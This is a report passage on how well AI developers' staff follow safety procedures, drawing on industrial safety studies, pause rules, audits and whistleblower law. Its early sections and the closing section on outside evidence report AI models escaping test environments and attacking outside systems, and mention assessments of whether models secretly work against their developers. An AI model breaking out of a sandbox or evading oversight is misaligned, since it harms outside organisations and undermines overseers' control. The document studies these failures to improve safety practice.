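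On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learned only from talking to employees, though it may say so if OpenAI refuses. The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give outsiders the same access as employees. The condition on employee conversations is a particular problem for studying how staff respond to warnings, because much of that evidence exists only in what people remember.

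### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Similar failures have occurred at other developers. The New York Times reported that Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed cases in which their most advanced AI escaped a test environment and attacked other computer systems without the company's knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a research nonprofit, told the newspaper that OpenAI had shown especially poor security and careless training, but that its rivals were not much better.

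Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. Unlike in OpenAI's case, the mistake apparently came before the runs started, when someone set up the tests without proper isolation. A 30-minute rule for responding to alerts would have helped little if staff received no alert that the models were attacking real targets. An independent check of the isolation before each run would have been more likely to prevent the breaches.

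OpenAI has the largest known number of such incidents, but that may not mean its staff are the least careful. It has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations they affected, and a company that searches its records will find more incidents than one that does not. Outsiders have also added to the count. Origo reports that the security researcher Rowan Howard-Jones traced more than 16,000 probes of a United Nations statistics system between April and June to agents apparently linked to OpenAI. To compare the companies' rates, researchers would need to know how many runs each company had carried out and how thoroughly it had searched them.

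## What pooled survey studies say about leadership, training, tools and staffing

Most of the cases so far cover too few units to separate the possible causes. Psychologists have tried to address this problem by pooling survey results from many workplaces, a method called meta-analysis.

Most meta-analyses of safety average the correlations from different studies, usually giving larger studies more weight. As in the survey of American nuclear sites, a correlation of 0 means no link and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

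### What 90 studies found

In *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009) found 90 usable studies in articles published up to September 2008. The workers studied included Swedish fishermen, hairdressers and infantry soldiers. A few studies came from settings closer to this report's subject, such as hospitals, offshore oil platforms, a nuclear power plant and university laboratories.

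The table gives the main links with compliance, which the researchers defined as behaviour that the employer requires. All the figures compare individual workers.

| What the researchers measured | Samples | Workers | Correlation with compliance | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | 8 | 2,803 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| Selection, training and rewards | 3 | 544 | 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.85 |
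| Safety climate overall | 18 | 6,783 | 0.48 | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Colleagues' support for safety | 4 | 1,235 | 0.48 | 0.38 to 0.59 |
| Motivation to work safely | 4 | 868 | 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.68 |
| Supervisor's support for safety | 6 | 1,591 | 0.43 | 0.26 to 0.60 |
| Management commitment to safety | 6 | 1,949 | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.57 |
| Safety policies and procedures | 5 | 1,292 | 0.27 | 0.16 to 0.38 |
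| General quality of leadership | 3 | 925 | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Work pressure | 7 | 2,771 | −0.20 | −0.28 to −0.12 |

These figures are higher than the ones in the original surveys. A questionnaire measures anything imperfectly, which weakens its correlation with everything else, so the researchers adjusted for this. They divided each correlation by a term based on the reliability of the two measures, meaning how consistently each one measures the same thing. The average reliabilities give roughly the published figure for knowledge:

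0.46 ÷ √(0.784 × 0.734) ≈ 0.61

If scores follow a bell curve, a worker who scores above average on one of these measures has a chance of ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π of also scoring above average on compliance, where r is the correlation between the two. If the two were unrelated, the chance would be 50 per cent.

- General quality of leadership (0.24): about 58 per cent
- Safety climate (0.48): about 66 per cent
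- Safety knowledge (0.60): about 70 per cent

Even the strongest of these links has many exceptions, and their strength varies widely between workplaces. For supervisors' support, Christian and colleagues estimated that the true correlation would fall between 0.17 and 0.68 in the middle 80 per cent of settings, so a supportive supervisor seems to matter a great deal in some workplaces and not much in others.

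### Good bosses and bosses who care about safety

The low figure for leadership seems to contradict the cases, in which investigators repeatedly blamed or credited leaders. Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers sorted their measures. In this meta-analysis, "leadership" means how well a manager leads in general, such as whether staff get on well with the boss or find the boss inspiring. The researchers counted a supervisor's attention to safety as part of safety climate, and its correlation with compliance was 0.43.

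That difference makes sense, because a popular manager may never mention safety. The consultant who changed practice in one English intensive care unit had a nurse watch every central-line insertion, and no survey question about his general leadership would have measured that. The estimate for general leadership also comes from only three surveys, of British car workers, American construction labourers and steelworkers.

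In *Safety leadership*, Clarke (2013) pooled studies of two leadership styles. Transactional leaders set out what they expect and reward or correct people accordingly, and active ones look for problems before something goes wrong. Transformational leaders try to inspire people. Clarke concluded that active transactional leadership is important for getting staff to follow rules, while transformational leadership mainly encourages them to do more for safety than the rules require. She recommends combining the two.

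She also found that perceived safety climate accounted for part of the link between leadership and compliance, which suggests that leaders affect compliance partly by changing what staff believe the organisation expects. This would help to explain why the junior doctor who inserted lines with no protection except gloves paid more attention to one consultant's temper than to the written rule.

Leaders may have more influence over voluntary behaviour, such as raising concerns and helping colleagues, than over compliance. In the meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues, general leadership had a correlation of 0.35 with voluntary behaviour and 0.24 with compliance. The researchers warn that the confidence intervals overlap, and the higher figure comes from only 154 people. Still, the difference is consistent with *See something, say something*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 50,856 participants.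 It reports that people speak up about safety more when leaders and colleagues support safety, and that people who speak up also tend to comply more.

### Knowledge, workload and equipment

The strong result for knowledge is harder to reconcile with the cases. Hospital staff know they should wash their hands. In the Dutch ward trial, completing a knowledge quiz did not predict improvement. The Bedford pilots could do a proper control check when an instructor was watching.

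Part of the answer is probably that knowledge matters more for some procedures than for others. It is easy to know when to wash one's hands, but the panel operator at Texas City needed to understand why a tower might be overfilling, and Sheharbano Sangji needed to know how to handle a liquid that ignites in air. Workers also rated their own knowledge in most of these surveys, and someone who takes pride in working safely will tend to claim both to know the rules and to follow them.

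These findings do not show that more training would raise compliance by a similar amount. The 0.57 in the table combines training with hiring and rewards, and comes from only three samples.

Work pressure had the weakest link with compliance in the table. The correlation was almost twice as strong for groups (−0.38) as for individuals. However, 121 of the 182 groups appear to come from a single study of a steel company, where supervisors rated both pressure and compliance.

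The average may understate the effect of overwork for two reasons. First, a correlation describes a steady trend, but staff may cope with a growing workload until suddenly nobody is free to do a two-person task, as happened to the Canadian nurses with six babies to look after. Second, workloads differ in kind. *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) found that the most important type of job demand varied by industry, while a supportive environment was consistently the most important resource. If long hours are the main problem in one industry and physical danger in another, an average across industries will make each look less important than it is in that industry.

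The pooled surveys did not measure whether equipment worked. Christian and colleagues had a category for how workers rated their employer's safety policies and procedures, but none for tools. The surveys therefore do not show whether the McCain's touch-screen or the broken gauge at Texas City was typical. They did not measure staffing levels either, because the researchers asked people how pressed they felt and did not count how many were on duty.

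### Why oil workers bent the rules

A survey of offshore oil workers went further into the reasons for deliberate violations. Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, in *Bending The Rules*, describe a study from the mid-1990s of 182 operators and supervisors in the North Sea. They found that four factors predicted how much someone broke the rules:

- **Expectation:** the person expects to have to bend the rules to get the work done.
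- **Powerfulness:** the person feels skilled and experienced enough not to need the procedure.
- **Opportunity:** the person sees chances to take a short cut or do the job better.
- **Poor planning:** nobody has prepared the work properly, so people solve problems as they arise.

Together, these four factors accounted for 62 to 64 per cent of the variation in rule-breaking. A model based on the idea that people break rules unless someone watches and punishes them explained only 20 per cent. Adding it to the four factors raised the total from 62 to 67 per cent.

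The four factors fit several of the cases. The foreman with one chainsaw operative could not meet his schedule while following the rules. The pilots at Bedford had long experience, which might have made a checklist feel unnecessary.

The figure of 64 per cent is too high to take at face value, though, because the workers reported both their rule-breaking and its supposed causes. A worker who breaks a rule every week will expect to break it next week, so "expectation" may largely describe past behaviour rather than explain it.

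The comparison with punishment is also less clear than it looks. If the two models explain 62 and 20 per cent separately but 67 per cent together, they must overlap:

62 + 20 − 67 = 15 percentage points

Either model could explain those 15 points. Hudson and colleagues accept that planning and expectation had already accounted for much of the effect of supervision, which is unsurprising since supervisors usually plan the work.

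They also say that close supervision and the threat of punishment predicted little because Shell's companies in the North Sea had already dealt with those problems. If nearly everyone on a platform has an attentive supervisor, supervision cannot explain why some people break more rules than others. Supervision could still make a large difference at a company like SK Travel, where only the two pilots were in a position to check. This is probably why the study's findings seem to conflict with Clarke's meta-analysis, which linked active supervision to compliance.

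An earlier survey by the same team suggests that counting violations misses much of the risk. It found that 43.7 per cent of offshore workers had recently broken rules. Another 33.8 per cent had not, but would have had little problem doing so. Only 22.5 per cent had kept to the rules and were uncomfortable about breaking them.

Hudson and colleagues rank better planning, better procedures and coaching above training, incentives and attempts to catch offenders. They warn that training can make people more confident that they do not need the procedure. They also do not favour hiring obedient people. On Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that burned in 1988, most of those who followed the emergency instructions gathered in the accommodation block and died. The ranking of remedies is plausible, but the survey did not test any of them.

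### How these estimates can mislead

In the studies of how individual workers saw their safety climate, 92 per cent of the outcome measures came from the workers themselves. A worker's general contentment could therefore have raised both ratings, and the effect can be sizeable. Suppose that general contentment has a correlation of 0.5 with each rating and that the two have nothing else in common:

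0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

That is about as large as the published figure for general leadership, which comes from three surveys in which workers rated both their leaders and themselves. No one knows how large the effect of contentment was, but it could account for the whole result.

The findings for safety climate are more reliable. When Christian and colleagues compared groups, climate had a correlation of 0.69 with safety behaviour recorded by observers or in files, and 0.59 with behaviour that workers reported themselves. The correlation with accidents was also stronger in official or medical records (−0.42) than in workers' own reports (−0.21). If the link existed only because workers described themselves too favourably, it should have been weaker in the records. Some of these estimates come from very few groups, so the differences between them may be due to chance, but there was no sign that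 the link disappeared when the outcome data came from someone other than the workers.

The records do not show which came first, and only about ten of the 90 studies followed people over time. Morrow and colleagues also could not tell which came first from their nuclear survey.

The causes are also hard to separate because leaders control many of them. A refinery manager who cuts the number of operators increases their workload, leaves less time for training and gives them a reason to doubt that management cares about safety. These would appear in a survey as separate problems. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. The squares of the six largest correlations in the table add up to more than 150 per cent of the variation in compliance, which would be impossible if the six measures were independent of one another. It therefore makes little sense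 to rank leadership, training and workload by their correlations and put money only into the top one.

Another problem is that accidents are rare. Suppose one crew has a serious accident every 50 years on average, and a second crew is twice as likely to have one. In any given year, the first has a 98 per cent chance of no accident and the second a 96 per cent chance, so a researcher looking at one year of records would almost certainly see no difference. Most studies therefore count minor injuries, which are common enough to analyse but are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. BP, for example, had an explosion when its injury rate was at its lowest.

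Christian and colleagues searched only for articles in peer-reviewed journals. Researchers who find no link between leadership and safety may have more trouble getting published. If so, the averages are somewhat too high.

### Experiments are scarce

The best way to find out whether leaders change compliance is to change what some leaders do and measure the result. Very few of the 90 studies did anything like this. Fellner and Sulzer-Azaroff (1984) altered an aspect of management commitment in a paper mill while observers recorded compliance in 17 groups. Dov Zohar's 2002 study also deliberately changed management practice, in 33 groups of equipment maintenance workers and their supervisors, and someone other than the workers recorded minor accidents.

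Experiments like these are much better evidence of cause than surveys that ask people about their boss. But the experiments were small, and the meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues averaged them with ordinary surveys, so it cannot show whether their results differed. The Dutch ward trial is stronger evidence on compliance than any of the pooled correlations.

### Setting the cases beside the causes

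The next table applies a similar standard to the cases. "Tested" means researchers measured or changed the cause and compared it with recorded behaviour. "Inferred" means investigators argued for the cause from interviews, documents or the course of events. "Absent" means the evidence does not cover the cause or show a clear role for it, though the cause may still be important.

| Case | Leadership | Training | Tools and procedures | Staffing and workload | Monitoring and sanctions |
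|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central lines in intensive care | Inferred | Absent | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Hospital hand washing | Tested | Tested, little effect | Absent | Tested | Tested |
| US Navy ships | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Missile crews and Army units | Inferred | Absent | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Aircrews | Inferred | Absent | Inferred | Tested, no effect of late flights | Inferred |
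| BP refineries | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Nuclear power plants | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| University laboratories | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Absent | Inferred |
| OpenAI | Inferred, disputed | Absent | Inferred | Absent | Inferred |

Leadership appears in every row, but researchers have tested its effect properly only for hand washing, a simple task that staff repeat many times a day. Investigators may find leadership everywhere partly because they always look for it. They interview the people in charge and read their emails, and almost any organisation that has had an accident has a manager who could have acted differently.

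The case for tools and procedures is probably stronger than the table suggests. Nobody has tested it experimentally in these cases, and the meta-analysis did not measure equipment, but some of the inferences are very strong even without a survey. For example, a doctor in Michigan could not easily use chlorhexidine if the hospital did not stock it in the kit.

Researchers have likewise only inferred the normalisation of deviance. Sedlar and colleagues linked it to production pressure, culture and a lack of bad consequences, but they call their framework preliminary and say it still needs testing with new data.

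The table has no column for safety maturity because the cases contain almost no information on it. Christian and colleagues did not include maturity level among the predictors they pooled either. To test whether maturity scores predict compliance, assessors would have to rate many units without knowing how well each one followed its procedures, and observers would then have to count violations in all of them. In these cases, only SK Travel's score can be checked against recorded behaviour, and it gave no indication that the pilots habitually skipped the control check.

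## Which findings apply to AI developers' staff

The strongest evidence on compliance comes from hand washing by nurses, whose work has little in common with AI research. Nurses repeat this one step dozens of times a shift, they all know what it is, and an observer can see whether they do it. A manager at an AI developer who wants to copy a method from a hospital or an airline needs to know which of these conditions the method depended on.

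### What the findings depended on

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases. "Quick feedback" means people soon learned whether they had acted correctly, either from the consequences or because someone measured what they did.

| Finding | Stable task | Known correct action | Visible non-compliance | Quick feedback | Many comparable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership training raised hand washing on Dutch wards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
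| Agreement among senior staff helped central-line care | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Recorder data exposed pilots' skipped control checks | Yes | Yes | Only in recordings | No | Yes |
| Quick corrections went with compliance at nuclear plants | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Waivers became routine for Navy ships in Japan | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Impossible requirements led to false Army reports | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
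| BP's bonuses rewarded low injury rates over process safety | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Well-funded scientists had more violations | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |

The hand-washing programme met nearly all of these conditions, while most of the findings about failure met fewer. Navy waivers became routine partly because ships kept completing their missions, and Army officers could file false reports because nobody saw what they had skipped. Explanations of how procedures fail may therefore apply to AI developers more readily than methods of getting staff to follow them.

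Hatz (2025) drew a similar distinction in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear technology. A past failure can serve as a warning even when two fields differ greatly, but copying a policy directly requires the fields to be closely similar. The works reviewed deal with governments and regulators more than with staff, but the reasoning also applies to staff.

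Slow feedback may be less of an obstacle to applying these findings to AI developers than it seems. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of rough notes on the forum LessWrong, argues that a mistake in a nuclear plant or hospital usually leads to an accident quite soon, which is not true of AI research. But the Bedford pilots and the Texas City operators departed from procedure many times before an accident happened. Hospital staff got useful feedback mainly because someone counted infections or watched people wash their hands. AI developers can collect similar data, since software already records much of what their staff do.

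### Four jobs at an AI developer

Researchers design and train models, and evaluation staff test what the models can do. On-call responders deal with alerts at any hour. Release managers decide whether a model is ready for customers. These jobs meet the five conditions to very different degrees, though this is again a judgement.

| Staff | Stable task | Known correct action | Visible non-compliance | Quick feedback | Many comparable units |
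|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | No | Often not | Partly | Rarely | No |
| Evaluation staff | Partly | Yes for isolating a test, less so for interpreting it | Yes, if software records the set-up | Sometimes | Many runs |
| On-call responders | Mostly | Yes, if the rule names one | Yes, from time stamps | Often within days | Many alerts |
| Release managers | Mostly | Yes, if the company sets thresholds beforehand | Yes, from approvals | Rarely | Few launches |

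Researchers are the hardest staff to write rules for. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), most AI researchers do not understand how to reduce the overall risk from AI, and work that improves a safety score may not make models safer relative to their growing abilities. If so, nobody can yet write a full list of correct steps for research. But a company can write clear rules for the many routine tasks researchers do, such as connecting a model to the internet or changing a shared testing tool.

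Evaluation staff can isolate a test properly and still get a misleading result. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says that companies' published evaluations may not have represented how they used their models. An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the test procedure would miss this problem.

On-call responders have the most in common with nurses and pilots, because they make many similar decisions and leave a record of each. Release managers make far fewer decisions, usually close to a deadline and with senior colleagues waiting. They are more like the commander in Japan who had to waive a missing certification or lose the use of a ship he needed.

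### The case for high-reliability practices

Many people who want AI developers to change point to high-reliability organisations, which do complex and dangerous work with very few serious accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) traces the idea to Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues, who studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. Later researchers described five shared habits:

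- Preoccupation with failure: staff treat a near miss as a sign of trouble, not as proof that the safeguards worked.
- Reluctance to simplify: they distrust labels that make a new problem look familiar.
- Sensitivity to operations: they watch what is happening now, not just the plan.
- Commitment to resilience: they train to contain a failure and recover from it.
- Deference to expertise: the person who knows most about a problem decides, whatever their rank.

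*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* argues that in high-risk uses, the AI system and the people around it must together work in this way. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code for safety researchers built on similar principles, with public audits and criticism from outsiders. In his essay on leaving OpenAI, quoted in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, David Robinson called for companies to run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports". He argued that because people will sometimes make mistakes, a company needs enough layers of protection to prevent one mistake from leading to disaster.

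That reasoning is sound, but the evidence that a company can become safer by adopting these habits is much weaker. Researchers chose the original organisations because they already had good records. According to the LessWrong notes, *Managing the Unexpected*, a handbook on the subject, recommends changes to an organisation's culture without making clear whether anyone had tried them successfully. The notes also cite a group of hospitals whose reported serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. Those figures depended on staff reporting unusual events, so some of the fall could reflect what people chose to report.

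Deference to expertise could even cause problems at an AI developer because, according to the notes, the people who know most about designing a model may not be used to thinking about how it could go wrong. The writer suspected that AI research is more like designing new aircraft than flying them, but had not found any research on this.

### When borrowed rules become ritual

A checklist helps only if the people who write it know the right steps. If they don't, staff may fill it in anyway, and managers may wrongly conclude that the work is safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) bases this objection on past disasters and their parallels in AI. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's performance.) The paper argues that written descriptions of a model or its training data reduce risk only when people use them to make decisions. Otherwise, these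 documents can become "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase taken from the scholar Michael Power.

They apply the same warning to culture, citing a criticism by Silbey, who also co-wrote the studies of university laboratories, that engineers often talk about safety culture as if they could install it like an operating system. A good culture can make it acceptable for a junior employee to object to a launch, but whether the objection stops the launch depends on whether leaders have already decided to accept the resulting loss. Appointing a devil's advocate is no substitute, because experiments have found that the role has little effect when colleagues know the dissent isn't genuine.

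*Unsafe at any AUC* argues from history, which other scholars can read differently. Kroll and colleagues write that investigators at Chernobyl found no departure from procedure by the operators, but Bourrier argued that operators there regularly broke safety rules. The warning about ritual does not depend on that dispute. The Army's training certificates and the safety audit that the Bedford pilots' employer passed are more direct evidence for it.

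Suppose a company requires its researchers to sign a form confirming that a new training method will not make a model deceptive. If nobody has a reliable test for deception, the signature shows only that the researcher has seen the form. After signing dozens of these forms, the researcher would probably give the question less thought, as Army officers did with their reports.

### Decisions that are routine enough for a rule

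The objection is much weaker for decisions that recur in nearly the same form. A responder can pause a run without knowing why the model misbehaved. A company can specify who may give a model internet access, who checks that a test is isolated, and which evaluations must be complete before launch.

Kroll and colleagues describe a precedent from the technology industry itself. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, persuade leaders to agree in advance on how much failure to accept. They call this allowance an error budget. For example, a service that should be available 99.9 per cent of the time would have the following budget for a 30-day month:

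30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 ≈ 43 minutes of downtime

If the service exceeds its budget, engineers can delay new features. Leaders can often override them, but the company deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards. The US Navy similarly required notice to a four-star commander for each exception to its rules.

Agreeing on a threshold early helps because staff do not have to win the argument again days before a launch. However, site reliability engineering works partly because an outage soon costs the company money. An AI agent that breaks into someone else's computer may cost its developer nothing unless somebody finds out. Kroll and colleagues accept that where a company's interests conflict with safety, pressure to act safely has to come from outside. Site reliability engineers also accept some downtime, which is a poor model for handling escapes from a test environment.

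Rules therefore work well for stop decisions, access and launch approvals. Experts still have to decide which behaviour makes an alert severe and which tests a model must pass, and to revise those decisions as models change.

### How a pause rule could wear down

Even a clear rule can lose its force. Suppose a developer adopts OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule for severe alerts. All the numbers that follow are invented. In a typical month:

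- Staff pause 20 runs.
- Eighteen of the alerts (90 per cent) turn out to be false.
- Each pause costs six researchers five hours, or 30 hours of work.

The cost of the rule is:

- Each month: 20 × 30 = 600 hours
- For each real problem caught: 600 ÷ 2 = 300 hours

Suppose one in 20 real problems would become a serious incident if the run continued, and each incident would take up 20,000 hours in repairs, investigation and suspended research.

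Expected saving for each real problem caught: 20,000 ÷ 20 = 1,000 hours

The rule saves more than three times what it costs, even without counting harm to anyone outside the company. But the people who apply it may not feel that it does. If ten responders share the alerts equally, each handles 12 in six months.

Chance that all 12 are false: 0.9¹² ≈ 28 per cent

More than a quarter of the responders would spend half a year interrupting colleagues without catching anything.

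Suppose a release is due and managers ask responders to "use their judgement" for a month. Responders let half the runs continue, but they can't tell which alerts are real, so about one of those runs has a real problem.

- Work saved: 10 × 30 = 300 hours
- Expected cost: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 hours

This is a bad bargain, but everyone can see the 300 hours, while the loss comes only about once in every 20 such months. If the company has six releases a year and relaxes the rule before each one:

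Chance of a year without an incident: 0.95⁶ ≈ 74 per cent

By the end of the year, the team would probably believe the rule had been too strict. Normalisation of deviance could begin this way, without anyone deciding to abandon the rule.

Managers could reduce the time lost to each pause, which is safer than raising the threshold for a severe alert because a higher threshold could also exclude some real problems. If engineers could save a run so that each researcher lost one hour per pause instead of five, the monthly total would fall from 600 hours to 120. Managers could also tell all the responders whenever one of them catches a real problem.

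The result depends heavily on how often a real problem becomes an incident, so each developer would need its own figures. If it were one time in 100, the expected saving would be 200 hours for each real problem, less than the original 300 hours spent following the rule. The company might still want the rule to protect outsiders, but it could not justify the rule by working time alone.

### Remedies worth borrowing

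For evaluation staff, the most useful remedy is probably an independent check before each run that the test is isolated from the internet. The checker should try to reach the internet from inside the test rather than rely on a colleague's assurance. Several people at Minot missed six nuclear warheads because they relied on such assurances. The checker should also have nothing to gain from the run starting on time.

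On-call responders need a named person with the authority to stop a run, and a deputy to call if that person does not answer. They also need someone who can correct a faulty rule within minutes, as engineers and foremen could at the American nuclear plants. Managers should also watch for tired responders. Nurses washed their hands less towards the end of a long shift, and a responder who has been up all night with false alarms may well be slower to act on the next alarm.

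For release managers, the lesson from the Navy is that whoever wants the launch should not also grant exceptions to safety procedures. The company should count the exceptions and treat a rising number as a warning. BP's experience suggests looking at pay as well, since a bonus tied mainly to launch dates would give release managers a reason to bypass any rule that delays a launch.

Written rules will influence researchers less than any other group of staff, but senior researchers can still set an example by following the rules on access and isolation. In university laboratories, well-funded scientists could ignore an inspector until their research was at stake. An AI developer could similarly put research at stake by withdrawing computing time from a team that keeps bypassing the rules, whoever leads it.

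Somebody outside each team should also review its records regularly. This would have exposed the Bedford pilots' habit, and it would show a manager which alerts people let pass. General appeals to integrity look less promising, given the cheating at Malmstrom. These conclusions are all inferred from other industries, so an AI developer would have to measure its own staff's behaviour to find out whether any of the remedies worked.

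### What laws, codes and auditors ask for

The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on the most serious risks, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), includes a measure to promote "a healthy risk culture". The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

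*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for developers' staff, explains that companies that sign the code must let people challenge decisions about risk and keep channels open for raising concerns. They must give risk managers enough resources and independence, along with incentives to estimate risk correctly. They also promise to remind workers every year of their whistleblower policy and not to retaliate against anyone who reports serious risks to the authorities. An inspector could easily check that a company has sent the reminder, but would need interviews to find out whether staff feel able to challenge a decision.

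A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. The fines give companies a good reason to comply, but also a reason to write vaguer commitments.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers in two tiers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. California law protects all employees who report a violation of the law, but only "covered employees", who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The institute considers the boundaries of that group unclear, so a researcher who works on safety only occasionally may not know whether they are protected.

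Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An ambiguous alert during a test would rarely be enough evidence of such a risk. An employee might have a stronger legal position if they reported that the company had broken its own framework.

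Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports a concern a monthly update, according to the statute text on FindLaw. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* adds that developers must tell directors and officers about these reports at least quarterly, except for any report that accuses them. These requirements address a weakness in several of the cases, where people raised a problem and never learned what happened to it. But monthly updates are too slow for a responder who wants to stop a run immediately.

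State requirements may not last. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a leaked draft of a federal bill that would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. He says Anthropic had been promoting the bill. Wiblin is campaigning for more outside pressure on AI companies, and the text was only a draft.

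Auditors could go further than these laws. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine a developer as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would interview staff and read internal records. They would periodically reassess things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and carry out extra reviews after serious incidents. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They say current practice reaches only the lowest and the top two are not yet feasible. They also warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Comparing staff interviews with time-stamped logs would help to prevent this, because an auditor who sees only prepared answers may learn very little about how staff work on an ordinary on-call shift.

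### What outsiders know about compliance

No independent body appears to have published figures on how often AI developers' staff follow their safety procedures. Several organisations have rated the developers' documents instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave eight of 12 developers 10 per cent or less for risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 per cent, for a framework that mentions regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. xAI received 50 per cent, and the raters cited its statement that it "seriously considers safety and security", which a company can write without changing what its staff do.

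Published policies have the same limitation. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of seven developers whose full whistleblowing policy was public, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). A year later, its employees told reporters that managers had set their warnings aside.

Accounts from people who know the companies come closer to describing how staff behave, but they are hard to check. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's technical staff have a greater sense of responsibility than those at other developers, though he thinks even they underestimate the problem. His comparison is based on conversations, and the people who talk to a blogger about safety may not be typical.

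A lawsuit against OpenAI and outside assessments of the company could produce better evidence. California's suit alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case could make public internal messages and logs like the NASA records that Vaughan used. The outside assessors at OpenAI have access to monitoring systems and can talk to staff. Apollo Research will see records of interventions, which might show how quickly people responded to alerts. However, its assignment is to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them, so it may never publish figures on staff.

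### Studies that could measure it

Researchers could learn a good deal from alert logs that developers already keep. For each severe alert, they would record whether staff had paused the run or shown the alert to be false within the time limit. They could then compare the two weeks before a release with other weeks. Suppose that compliance is 90 per cent normally and 75 per cent before a release. A standard formula gives the number of alerts needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference:

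7.84 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 97 alerts in each group

A company with 20 alerts a month and a release every two months, as in the invented example, would take about 20 months to collect enough pre-release alerts. Four similar companies could do it in about five months by pooling anonymous records, as aircraft operators did for the study of control checks. The comparison would need more data if several alerts came from the same run or the same responder.

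Researchers could not tell from logs whether staff had judged an alert correctly, since nobody may ever discover what the model was doing. Unannounced drills would solve this problem, because the researchers would know the right answer. They could also test a remedy by introducing it to some teams before others, in random order. For instance, the first teams might get a named person with authority to stop a run while the rest kept the existing arrangement. Drills would have to be rare, because frequent ones would add to the false alarms that make staff less likely to follow a pause rule.

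To learn why staff let a run continue, researchers would have to ask them soon afterwards, while they still remembered what they had known at the time. Staff are unlikely to be frank if their managers can identify them, so the developer and the researchers would need to agree before the study that managers would not see individual answers. They would also need to agree that the developer could remove trade secrets from the report but not unfavourable findings.
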